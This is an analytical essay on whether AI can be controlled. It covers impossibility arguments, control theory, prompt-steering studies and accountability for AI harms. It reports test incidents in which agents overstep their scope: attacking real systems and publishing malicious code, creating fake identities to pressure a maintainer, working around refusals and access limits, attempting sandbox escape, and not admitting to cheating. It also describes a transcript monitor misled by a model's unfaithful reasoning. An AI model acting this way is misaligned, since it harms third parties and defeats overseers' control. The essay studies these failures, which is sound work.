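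Safety researchers say that they need to control only the AI they build, not an arbitrary one, and CSER gave the same reply to the theorem on containment. Yampolskiy doubts that safety researchers will build the first general AI. He observes that a large machine-learning conference may draw 10,000 people and its safety workshop 100. Even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as the rest, they would have only about a 9% chance of building it first, leaving a 91% chance that nobody designed it for safety.

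The arithmetic is right, but it is based on the assumption that every researcher has an equal chance of building the first general AI. A few companies train the most capable models, and their decisions matter far more than attendance at a workshop. Someone who has never attended one may still test a model before releasing it.

One weakness of the claim that designers decide an AI's goals is that developers don't write the rules that result from training. They might try to have the AI learn what people want by watching them, but Yampolskiy cites a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone does not reveal what someone wants. A man who loses a game of chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well towards that end, and the moves are the same in both cases. To tell which he wanted, an observer has to assume something about how well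 he plans. People usually make such assumptions correctly, so the result doesn't rule out learning what people want from their behaviour, but more observations can't replace the assumptions.

Who bears the burden of proof depends on the claim. Yampolskiy is right that a company proposing to build something that could kill everyone should have to show that it is acceptably safe, as an aircraft maker does. But an aircraft maker shows this with tests and analysis, not with a proof that no aircraft will ever crash. Anyone who claims that control is impossible has to support that claim too, and the lack of a proof that control is possible is not evidence for it. Yampolskiy writes that only a mathematical proof that AI safety is possible could definitively disprove his findings. However, finding a false premise would be enough to refute his argument, which would leave open whether control is possible.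 On present evidence, nobody knows whether people could control a superintelligence.

### Results from control theory

Linda Linsefors, commenting on von Wendt and Ellen's summary, thought it focused on some of the paper's weakest parts and neglected the impossibility results from other fields. The most relevant of these come from control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots and thermostats.

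One argument that it is impossible uses the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. Its slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Yampolskiy argues that people cannot model a superintelligence and so cannot regulate it. *Impossibility Results in AI* points out that the theorem concerns the simplest of the optimal regulators. A regulator that is good enough, such as a thermostat, need not be optimal.

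Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a regulator needs roughly as many different responses as there are kinds of disturbance. Suppose 12 disturbances can occur, and any given response leads to a different outcome for each of them. A regulator with three responses can then narrow the outcomes to four at best. A superintelligence could do far more things than people have responses to. But the law applies only if one response can't deal with several disturbances, and an off switch can. Cutting the power to a machine tool stops it whatever it was doing. Yampolskiy replies that an advanced system might resist being switched off. That would be a serious problem, but his survey with Brcic lists this as proved only under limited assumptions.

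Ashby also observed that a regulator that works by correcting errors can never be perfect, because it can act only after an error has occurred. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating only once the room is slightly too cold. This is harmless in a living room, but not where the first error could be impossible to recover from.

### Measuring controllability

Control theorists also have an exact definition of controllability. A system is controllable if its inputs can bring it from any starting point to any state in the range of interest. The states its inputs can bring it to from a given starting point are called the reachable set. For a car with its steering jammed straight, that set includes only places directly ahead or behind.

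In the past few years, researchers have applied this to language models. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) calls a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some prompt makes the model produce it almost certainly. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, measured something more limited. They took passages from Wikipedia, chose a target for the next token and had an algorithm search for a short prompt which, placed before the passage, would make that token the model's top choice. They call a model *k*-ε controllable on a set of such pairs if

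probability that no prompt of at most *k* tokens reaches the target ≤ ε

More than 97% of the time, the search found a prompt of up to ten tokens that made the model produce the token that actually came next in the passage. When the target was one of the 75 tokens with the highest probability under the model, the search succeeded at least 85% of the time. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. These figures are minimums, since the search may have missed prompts that work.

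High controllability in this mathematical sense is not reassuring, because the definition doesn't account for who is steering the model. If a short string of odd tokens can make a model say almost anything, an attacker can use it as well as the owner. A safe system should be easy to steer towards some outputs, but only for the right people, and impossible to steer towards others.

By 2026 this had become a small field. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, review ways to steer a model through its prompts, weights or internal activations. In *GenCtrl*, an Apple-led study, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) ask whether users can reliably steer the models at all. They treat a conversation as a control process in which the user's messages are the inputs and the output is a measurable property of the response, such as a text's formality or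 the number of cars in an image. They sample many inputs, record the resulting values, and repeat this from different opening prompts. The controllable set consists of the values they can reach from every opening prompt.

The method needs no access to the model's internals and comes with a guarantee. Suppose that we sort the possible outputs into *N* ranges and want to find every range that comes up with probability at least *p*. The required number of samples, *m*, is

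*m* ≥ the larger of *N* and log(δ/*N*) / log(1 − *p*)

where δ is the chance we accept of missing one. With ten ranges, *p* = 5% and δ = 5%, 104 conversations from each opening are enough.

Cheng and colleagues found that language models and image generators were "seldom controllable on simple tasks", and that results varied greatly with the model, the task and the set-up. This is compatible with the findings of Bhargava and colleagues, who searched for the best prompt to produce a single token from a single starting point. Cheng and colleagues sampled prompts and required the same range of results from every starting point, which is closer to what a customer expects.

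Neither study involves a system more capable than its users or with any reason to resist them, so neither tests Yampolskiy's claim. The guarantee is also least useful for rare disasters, because the method ignores any outcome less likely than *p*. To look for an outcome that occurs in one in a million conversations, a tester with the same ten ranges would need about 5.3 million conversations from each opening. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of messages the tester had sampled.

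## How far do developers control the AI systems in use now?

Developers can usually get useful work out of today's AI systems and can stop them quickly once they notice a problem. They are worse at keeping the systems within limits, and in one case took about seven months to notice a breach. "Control" therefore covers at least four abilities. Suppose that a customer asks an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, to book a flight. We can ask:

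- whether it books the right flight
- whether it stays within its authorised scope, for example by paying only with the card it was given
- whether someone can stop it halfway
- whether its developer can withdraw or replace the model if the mistakes continue

Developers train models to follow instructions and stay within limits. They also set permissions, which determine the files, accounts and websites an agent can reach. Filters, often called classifiers, block dangerous requests and actions. Monitors, which are often AI models themselves, check what an agent does and alert a person or halt the work. In a staged release, a few people use a new model first, so that its faults show up while the damage is still small. Of these methods, only training changes the model itself; the others limit what it can do or how much harm it can cause.

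### Getting the task done

Agents that succeed 46% of the time, as OpenAI's did on research tasks of two to four hours, are much more useful if they report their failures. OpenAI tested whether its models do this by giving them tasks that needed a web search and making the search tool unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra. On coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, such as claims to have checked something the model had not, Sol made such reports four times as often as Astra. Because OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke dishonesty, these ratios show an improvement but not how often either model misleads ordinary users.

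An agent can also complete a task in a way nobody wanted. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, calls it cheating when a model takes an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach its goal. AISI found that every model it tested for this attempted to cheat, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

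### Staying within scope

OpenAI compared how often Sol and Astra overstepped limits in several tests, all without the safeguards that surround its released products:

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a second model's refusal to allow a command | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to work around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside a nearly impossible hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
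| Caused an unwanted outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Did so when it also had a confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The confirmation policy is a set of instructions on when to stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. It cut Sol's unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% without anyone explaining what happened inside the network, which is good evidence for the engineering reply. The policy helped Astra less, and Astra's data leaks did not fall (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it).

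A model that scores 0% may still overstep occasionally. If it does so in 1% of runs, and the runs are independent, there is still about a 5% chance that 300 runs will all be clean. A tester who saw 300 clean runs therefore could not confidently rule out a rate just under 1%. At that rate, an agent that did 100,000 similar tasks a day would overstep nearly 1,000 times a day. OpenAI also cautions that Astra's 0% scores do not show that it will respect every limit elsewhere.

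OpenAI also simulated Astra's work on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, though it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval. However, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by reading the models' chains of thought, and Astra's reveal less than Sol's. Astra may therefore have received fewer flags partly because its misbehaviour was harder to detect.

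AISI's simulation ranked the two models in the opposite order. AISI reported in September that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, someone slips malicious code into software that other people install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for a pre-release version of Astra and 6.3% for Sol. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber filters, and every target was simulated. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out such independent findings, although the system card included them.

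Both sets of results may be right, because they come from different situations. The Next Web's figures also count completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness:

rate of completed attacks = rate of attempts × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and Sol succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%. That would produce almost exactly the published rates, even though Astra was no more likely than Sol to attempt an attack. To find out whether it was more likely to, we would need to compare how often each model made an attempt.

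### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

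By these figures, Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These rates are poor estimates of how often either model would overstep again, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained line of activity.

The conditions were also far from ordinary use. AISI had told the agents to break into networks, turned off the developers' cyber filters and left the internet open so that agents could download tools. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no solution within its scope. OpenAI (2026) reports that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet. These mistakes do not fully explain the behaviour,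 because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. Reports from ordinary use describe milder cases, such as an AI system that deleted and archived large numbers of emails against explicit instructions (Milli Chronicle, 2026).

### Breaches during Anthropic's tests

Before the UK incident, Anthropic's models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises, as the company disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or other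 production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model compromised another company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real.

Anthropic found these breaches in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. That rate is low partly because few runs put a model in this situation, and a fault that is very rare on average can still be likely in particular circumstances. Anthropic replayed the transcript of the UK incident from a particular point, and Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays. Three other models did so in 0–13%.

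In July, Anthropic called the breaches "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test. In September, after replaying the transcripts with altered evidence, Anthropic concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It regretted relying on the models' stated beliefs.

The replays also show what would have restrained them. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unaltered replays, and in about 67% when the researchers added a record showing that the company was genuine. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, and most of the remaining activity was harmless reading. A firm message from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 was already treating the company as real but assumed that it had permission, so correcting that assumption made the difference.

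Mythos 5 was harder to restrain. Making it clearer that the internet was real barely changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study of the UK incident for AISI, found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce how often it attacked, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The AISI study also found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models.

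In September, OpenAI also disclosed that its own agents had probed American government websites over the summer, including a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme.

### Stopping an agent

AISI and Anthropic could stop their agents quickly but were slow to notice that they needed to. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the security alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day its review began, but that review came months after the first breaches. A later search found a fourth incident, from January. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything either.

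In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but a misconfiguration prevented this. It tried to abort seven more times, and it also went on to break into other people's systems. None of these accounts describes an agent that resisted being stopped, so they do not test Yampolskiy's worry that an advanced system might.

Faster detection requires monitors that watch an agent while it works. AISI is adding them to its tests, and OpenAI requires them for all internal use of Astra with tools. Anthropic checked which of its safeguards would have caught the three breaches it disclosed in July. Its new live monitors caught them reliably, and the cyber filters on one released model would have blocked all three. A general check on coding agents' actions would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but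 only 7% of the research model's.

Anthropic also has a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. When the researchers hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. An unfaithful explanation can therefore be worse than none, at least for a monitor that relies on it. The good results for the live monitors are also weaker evidence than they seem, since Anthropic built those monitors after discovering the breaches. The results don't show how well the monitors would catch a different kind of misbehaviour.

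### Withdrawing a model or holding it back

A company can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended access to both. By 30 June the government had lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a limited group of approved American organisations. But if a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot withdraw the copies that people have downloaded. Switching off an agent also does not undo what it has done. AISI had to work with GitHub, the site that hosted the software project, to remove what the agents had left there.

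OpenAI has also shown that it can pause its own work. In August 2026, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It did so because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also paused internal uses of Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

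Less than a month later, an agent in training got past limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to the visits to government websites. Either way, OpenAI could halt training, but its stricter controls had not prevented another breach.

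OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of control, because the company acted on a fault before releasing the model. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI had planned a public release for October but dropped the plan because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

Tests before release will not catch everything. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, an earlier model, a 24-hour alignment review before using it widely inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. The institute concludes that control should depend more on staged release and live monitoring than on pre-release tests.

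### Poor engineering or a growing problem?

On the engineering reading of these incidents, people made mistakes they know how to avoid. They left internet connections open, wrote faulty prompts, failed to define the scope and monitored too little. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

On the other reading, more capable models will keep overstepping in ways their developers did not foresee. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. Leaving the connection open was a human mistake, but the same mistake becomes more dangerous when the agent can write working malicious code and a convincing message to a stranger.

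If misbehaviour simply grew with capability, newer models should do worse on the same test. Anthropic put several of its models through simulated versions of the incidents. One was a hacking exercise with no solution within its scope, and another tested whether models would try to get out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, during other technical work. The models run roughly from older to newer:

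| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 did unusually badly, but Mythos 5.1, which is more capable, did much better. This counts against a simple rule that more capable models are harder to control. The set-up is probably not the only cause either, because models in the same scenario behaved very differently.

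XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise a test. The newer models committed severely harmful acts only after stating that the environment was fake. Anthropic suspects the cause of the improvement is better training, but it warns that a model that thinks it is in a simulation is correct in these tests.

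To tell the two readings apart, testers would have to give successive models the same tasks, each with a legitimate solution, a clearly stated scope and no configuration errors. They would also have to count attempts to overstep separately from successes, and vary how real the targets look. If attempts nearly vanished in well-built tests and stayed rare as models improved, poor engineering would explain most of the record. If attempts persisted or became more common, better test environments would only be containing the problem, not fixing it. Developers would also need to publish how often agents overstep per million ordinary tasks, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass all of these tests.

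## Who is responsible when a system fails that nobody can explain?

Nobody can fully explain why Mythos 5 pressed a stranger to accept malicious code. But we know, without looking inside the model, that Anthropic trained it and that AISI ran the test with internet access left open. The engineering reply's claim that makers are responsible for their systems starts from these facts.

Being responsible for a failure can mean being to blame for it, having to compensate the victims, or having to prevent it from happening again. Suppose a bakery's driver runs a red light hidden behind a tree and injures a cyclist. The driver may be partly to blame, the bakery's insurer pays, and only the city can cut back the tree.

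### Kroll's argument

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that it is a mistake to call any software a pure black box. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People build or operate every software system for some purpose, and make choices and assumptions along the way.
2. Before using it, they decide that it is good enough for that purpose, so they have reasons for thinking so.
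3. Other people can examine those reasons and measure what the system does, even if they can't follow its inner workings.
4. When outsiders can't do this, somebody has withheld the information, never collected it or built the system without such checks in mind.
5. Opacity is therefore a result of people's choices and of who has power over whom.

Kroll uses terms from logic for two ways of understanding a system. One is intensional understanding, which means knowing what the makers designed the system to do, how, and why they chose that design over others. For example, a lending model might learn that well-dressed borrowers repay their loans. Even if the correlation is strong, a competent reviewer would reject the model because nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy.

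Extensional understanding comes from inputs, outputs and outcomes. Kroll's example is the news organisation ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, a tool that rates how likely arrested people are to be arrested again. The audit found that COMPAS wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones.

Kroll admits that the mechanics of learned models are hard to understand, and that understanding them may take experiments or new data. But he calls it "malpractice" to use a technology that is inadequate for its task, and rejects the excuse that nobody could have understood it.

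This is a good argument about who has to answer for a system, but a weaker argument that anyone understands it, because the reasons in the second step can be wrong. Anthropic, for example, had reasons to believe its hacking exercises had no internet access. An investigator can find that those reasons were bad and still not know why one model stopped when it recognised a real target and another carried on.

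The argument also works better for a lending model than for a chatbot. A lender can test whether borrowers repay, but people use a chatbot for poems, tax advice and code, so no single test shows it is fit for its purpose. Kroll could reply that a company shouldn't release a product without establishing what it is fit for. That may be right, but it is a judgment about the company's conduct and doesn't add to what anyone knows about the model.

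### Auditing the process

An auditor who checks a firm's accounts reads the books and doesn't scan the accountant's brain. Bryson takes the same view of audits under two European laws, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. In her 2026 talk, covered by InfoQ, she said that the AI Act requires anyone whose system could alter people's lives to do "decent DevOps", meaning orderly development, release and operation of software. An audit of this kind can examine:

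- **change logs**, which record who altered the system and which version was running when it failed
- **data provenance**, meaning where the training data came from and who selected and labelled it
- **test records**, including the failures and what the developers did about them
- **release decisions**, with the names of those who approved the product, the evidence they had and the risks they accepted.

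Kroll would add the alternatives that the designers considered, and why they rejected them.

Bryson places liability on the company as a whole, because there is rarely one programmer who should have reported the fault. A company that builds someone else's AI into its product needs a contract that lets it recover damages from the supplier. Carmakers have similar contracts with their parts suppliers, but a customer can still sue the carmaker over a faulty part.

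On her blog, Bryson defines accountability as the capacity to assign responsibility to the correct agency. She argues that an explanation is sufficient once people can assign accountability. By that standard, Waymo's report on the Phoenix crash is sufficient, since nobody doubts that Waymo is responsible for its car, but the report doesn't explain the low damage score. Similarly, a process audit can show that a company skipped its tests, but a company that ran every customary test may still release a model with a fault that none of them covered.

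### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can leave nobody responsible for the harm they do. He relied on two traditional conditions for responsibility, which Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, traces back to Aristotle. People must have enough control over what they do, and they must know what they are doing. Applied to blame, the argument is roughly this:

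1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. The makers and users of a machine that keeps learning cannot fully control or foresee its behaviour.
3. They are therefore not to blame for harm that results from that behaviour.
4. A machine is not a moral agent, so it can't be to blame either.
5. Nobody is to blame.

The conclusion doesn't follow if "foresee" means predicting each action, because knowing the failure rate can be enough for blame. Someone who fires a gun into a crowd can't foresee who will be hit, but we still blame him. Matthias also had in mind machines that continue learning during use, whereas many of today's models keep the same weights between releases, so developers can at least test the version customers will get.

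Nobody may be to blame when a model does something that no reasonable test would have revealed, as when a drug has a side effect too rare for any trial to detect. Bryson mentions that Americans call some weather disasters "acts of God". But companies sell AI systems, unlike storms, and a company that profits from a product may owe something to people the product harms, even if the company did nothing wrong.

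Coeckelbergh discusses systems that act too fast for people to intervene, such as automated trading and missile defence. Although no person controls the final decision, somebody decided to set the system up that way. He asks whether society should use such systems at all.

Responsibility is often hard to assign because many people each had a little control, which philosophers call "the problem of many hands". Coeckelbergh writes that after an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, the candidates for responsibility included the software developers, the carmaker, Uber, the car's user, the pedestrian and the state that regulated the car. Interpretability might show what went wrong in the network, but investigators also need records of who did what and when to divide responsibility among them.

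### Care, strict liability and the decision to deploy

One reply to Matthias is that makers have a duty of care. Courts can compare what the makers did with what competent people in their position would have done. Kroll points out that doctors can't foresee every outcome, yet we punish those whose work falls below the accepted standard. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer and colleagues warn that developers escape this judgment when everyone treats bugs as unavoidable. For new kinds of AI, however, people may not yet agree on what competent work looks like.

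Under strict liability, a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it took every reasonable care. Bryson notes that the EU's new Product Liability Directive covers digital products. Strict liability makes it much less important whether the manufacturer could have foreseen what the network would do, though some such laws excuse defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. The victim still has to show that a defect caused the harm, which is easy when a self-driving car hits a pole. It is harder when a diagnostic tool misses 2 tumours in 100 and doctors miss 4, because a miss may not count as a defect if the tool misses fewer tumours than doctors do.

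Other replies focus on the choice to build and use the system. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that every layer of a machine-learning system contains human intentions, and that existing law can assign responsibility for each layer. Nobody has to have intended the harm, because negligence doesn't require intent to harm. A company can also accept responsibility in advance for things it can't predict, much as a guarantor promises to repay a loan if the borrower doesn't. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) mentions that some makers of self-driving cars have promised to accept responsibility for accidents their cars cause.

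These replies show that responsibility can be assigned without explaining the model, but companies may still avoid responsibility. *No One to Blame* (2026), which draws on interviews with people who work on AI, describes how companies deflect accountability onto users or the AI itself through disclaimers, terms of service and design choices. Kroll would call this deflection a choice too, but recognizing it as one does not help the victim.

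### Who needs to understand the model?

*(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, separates blame from the obligation to compensate. It argues that deciding each requires different information and that deciding one does not settle the other.

Of the two, blame seems more likely to require some knowledge of the model, because it depends on what people knew or should have known. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* ties blame to sufficient knowledge of how the system functions. That knowledge doesn't have to be about the weights. A radiologist who knows that a tool fails on children's X-rays and relies on it for a child is to blame, whatever happens inside the network. But if an inexpensive inspection of the model would have revealed the fault, a developer who didn't do it may be negligent. Progress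 in interpretability could therefore raise the standard of care.

Compensation depends on whether the system caused the harm and who is legally required to pay. Cooper and colleagues note that societies may hold someone liable because of their wealth or position in an organisation, even if they did not directly cause the harm.

Victims may want reasons as well as money. Coeckelbergh argues that those who use AI owe an explanation to the people it affects. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) replies that good reasons for a model's outputs can be enough, even if those reasons did not produce the outputs. On this view, people can trust a model without an explanation if they can justify its outputs. That might satisfy a patient whose diagnosis was correct, but it is less useful to a patient who was misdiagnosed, because her doctors can justify having used the tool but not the diagnosis.

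*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) suggests avoiding the problem by giving AI a supporting role, so that people can explain the decision even if they can't explain the model. It advises against having people merely check the AI's outputs.

### How explanations can move the blame

Lima and colleagues argue that explanations produced after a decision can make it harder to hold developers to account. A system that appears to give reasons looks like an agent that acted on them, so people may blame the system and forget its developers. Explanations can also make the people subject to a decision seem to have more control over it than they do.

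The bank's true statement about the applicant's missed payments may lead her to blame herself for the refusal, although the bank chose the data, the model and the pass mark. If the model penalises missed payments too heavily, the explanation draws attention away from that flaw. Developers who decide which explanations people see could exploit this effect.

The evidence for this argument is indirect. Lima and colleagues cite experiments in which people blamed AI systems for harm. In one, people blamed an AI that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed a human judge. These experiments show that people blame machines, but not that explanations increase the blame.

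In a later experiment, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI. In one case, a fake-kidnapping scam succeeded with a voice cloned from a woman's TikTok videos. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI system. They then learned that an AI can't legally be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

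In the first round, 36% of participants put some blame on the AI. When they had to reassign that blame, some of it went to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of those cases, depending on how the researchers calculated the figure. The participants read a short text online and didn't hear evidence or deliberate as a real jury would. The experiment also didn't vary whether the AI explained itself, so it doesn't directly test Lima and colleagues' argument.

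Small shifts in blame can cost victims a lot. Suppose a victim suffers $100,000 in harm, and a juror who had put 20% of the fault on the AI moves 10 percentage points of it to the victim, who previously had none. Under the comparative negligence rule, the victim's compensation falls by 10%, to $90,000. Under contributory negligence, a victim with any share of the fault gets nothing. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making everyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care jointly liable, so the victim could recover the whole $90,000 from whichever of them can pay.

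### A clinical tool that errs

In 2023, families of patients who had died sued the American health insurer UnitedHealth Group, alleging that the algorithm nH Predict had wrongly denied follow-up care doctors had approved. Killoran and Park (2026) describe the dispute in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*. The families also allege that UnitedHealth knew the tool had a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the tool was only a clinical guide and never determined coverage.

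To assign blame, a court would mainly need to know what people at UnitedHealth knew and did. If the families are right, the evidence would be error figures, internal messages and records of appeals. If UnitedHealth is right, blame would depend on how its staff used the guide and whether they felt free to depart from it. Explaining how the algorithm works internally would not settle either point.

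The error rate would need checking. If it came from successful appeals, it might not apply to all denials, because patients are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. Out of 100,000 denials, fewer than 1,000 would lead to an appeal. If 90% of those appeals succeeded, we would still know little about the more than 99,000 denials that nobody appealed.

Blame would be harder to assign if the insurer had tested the tool carefully and found few errors overall, but the tool had failed badly for stroke patients who lived alone. The court would then have to ask whether a competent team would have checked that group. An explanation of the model might help by showing that living alone had an obvious and large influence on its predictions.

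To get compensation, a family would have to show that the patient was entitled to the care, that denying it caused harm, and that the insurer was responsible for the denial. The court might ask what the staff would have decided without the tool, and could use case files and testimony to find out. If the insurer had to pay for a fault in a tool it bought from another company, it might then recover the money under its contract with that company, as Bryson recommends.

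Preventing a recurrence may fall to yet another party. The insurer could withdraw the tool or have a doctor review every denial, even if nobody knows why the tool erred. But withdrawing the tool would lose any benefits it has. A reviewing doctor might approve too many of its mistakes, since Kroll notes that people tend to believe answers that come from a machine. The insurer would need the developer to repair the tool, even if the insurer was entirely to blame for how it was used.

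The developer would also have to look beyond the network. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) examines a racially biased algorithm for allocating healthcare and argues that social structures partly explain such outputs. Someone who could read every weight might still miss a cause such as how a society had treated its patients.

### What liability can change

Liability can make systems safer by giving companies a reason to take precautions. Ignoring reputation and regulation, a precaution pays for itself if

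cost of the precaution < harm it prevents × share of that harm the company would pay for

Suppose that extra testing costs $2 million and would prevent $10 million of harm to patients. A company that has to pay for all the harm ends up $8 million better off by testing. If only 1 in 10 victims ever claims, testing saves the company just $1 million in compensation, leaving it $1 million worse off. The company's incentive to test therefore depends heavily on whether victims can discover that a system harmed them, afford to sue and avoid taking the blame themselves.

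Badly designed liability can discourage safety work. If companies were liable only for faults they knew about, they would have a reason not to look for any. This is why courts also ask what a company should have known. Liability is least useful against the disasters that worry Yampolskiy most, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and nobody could sue after human extinction.

A company that expects to pay for every injury has a strong reason to find out why its model failed, but it can't fix the model if nobody knows how. It can test more, restrict the product or withdraw it. A judgment against the company doesn't change the model, which will make the same mistake again if it is still in use.

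## Can the cause of a failure be found without explaining the model?

To stop an AI system from repeating a mistake, its developer has to know what to change, which may not be the model. Investigators doing root-cause analysis often find preventable causes by reading logs, design rules and company procedures.

### The six steps

Suppose that a clinic finds its fridge too warm one morning and has to throw away its vaccines. An investigation would go roughly like this:

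1. **Preserve the evidence.** The clinic copies the fridge's temperature log before anyone resets it.
2. **Build a timeline.** The temperature began to rise at 2 a.m., when a cleaner was in the room. He remembers unplugging the fridge to use a vacuum cleaner.
3. **Ask what would have prevented the event.** A spare socket, a locked plug or an alarm would probably have saved the vaccines.
4. **Test each candidate cause.** Someone unplugs an identical fridge. If it takes six hours to get as warm as the first one did in two, then something else, perhaps an open door, was also to blame.
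5. **Correct it.** The clinic installs a second socket and an alarm.
6. **Check for recurrence.** Someone reads the log over the following months.

The clinic can find the cause without knowing what went on in the cleaner's brain, but it can't do so without the fourth step, which is easy to skip once the timeline seems convincing. This step can be easier with software, because engineers can replay recorded inputs with one condition changed. They can do this only if someone kept the inputs and the exact version of the model that failed.

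### The Uber crash in Tempe

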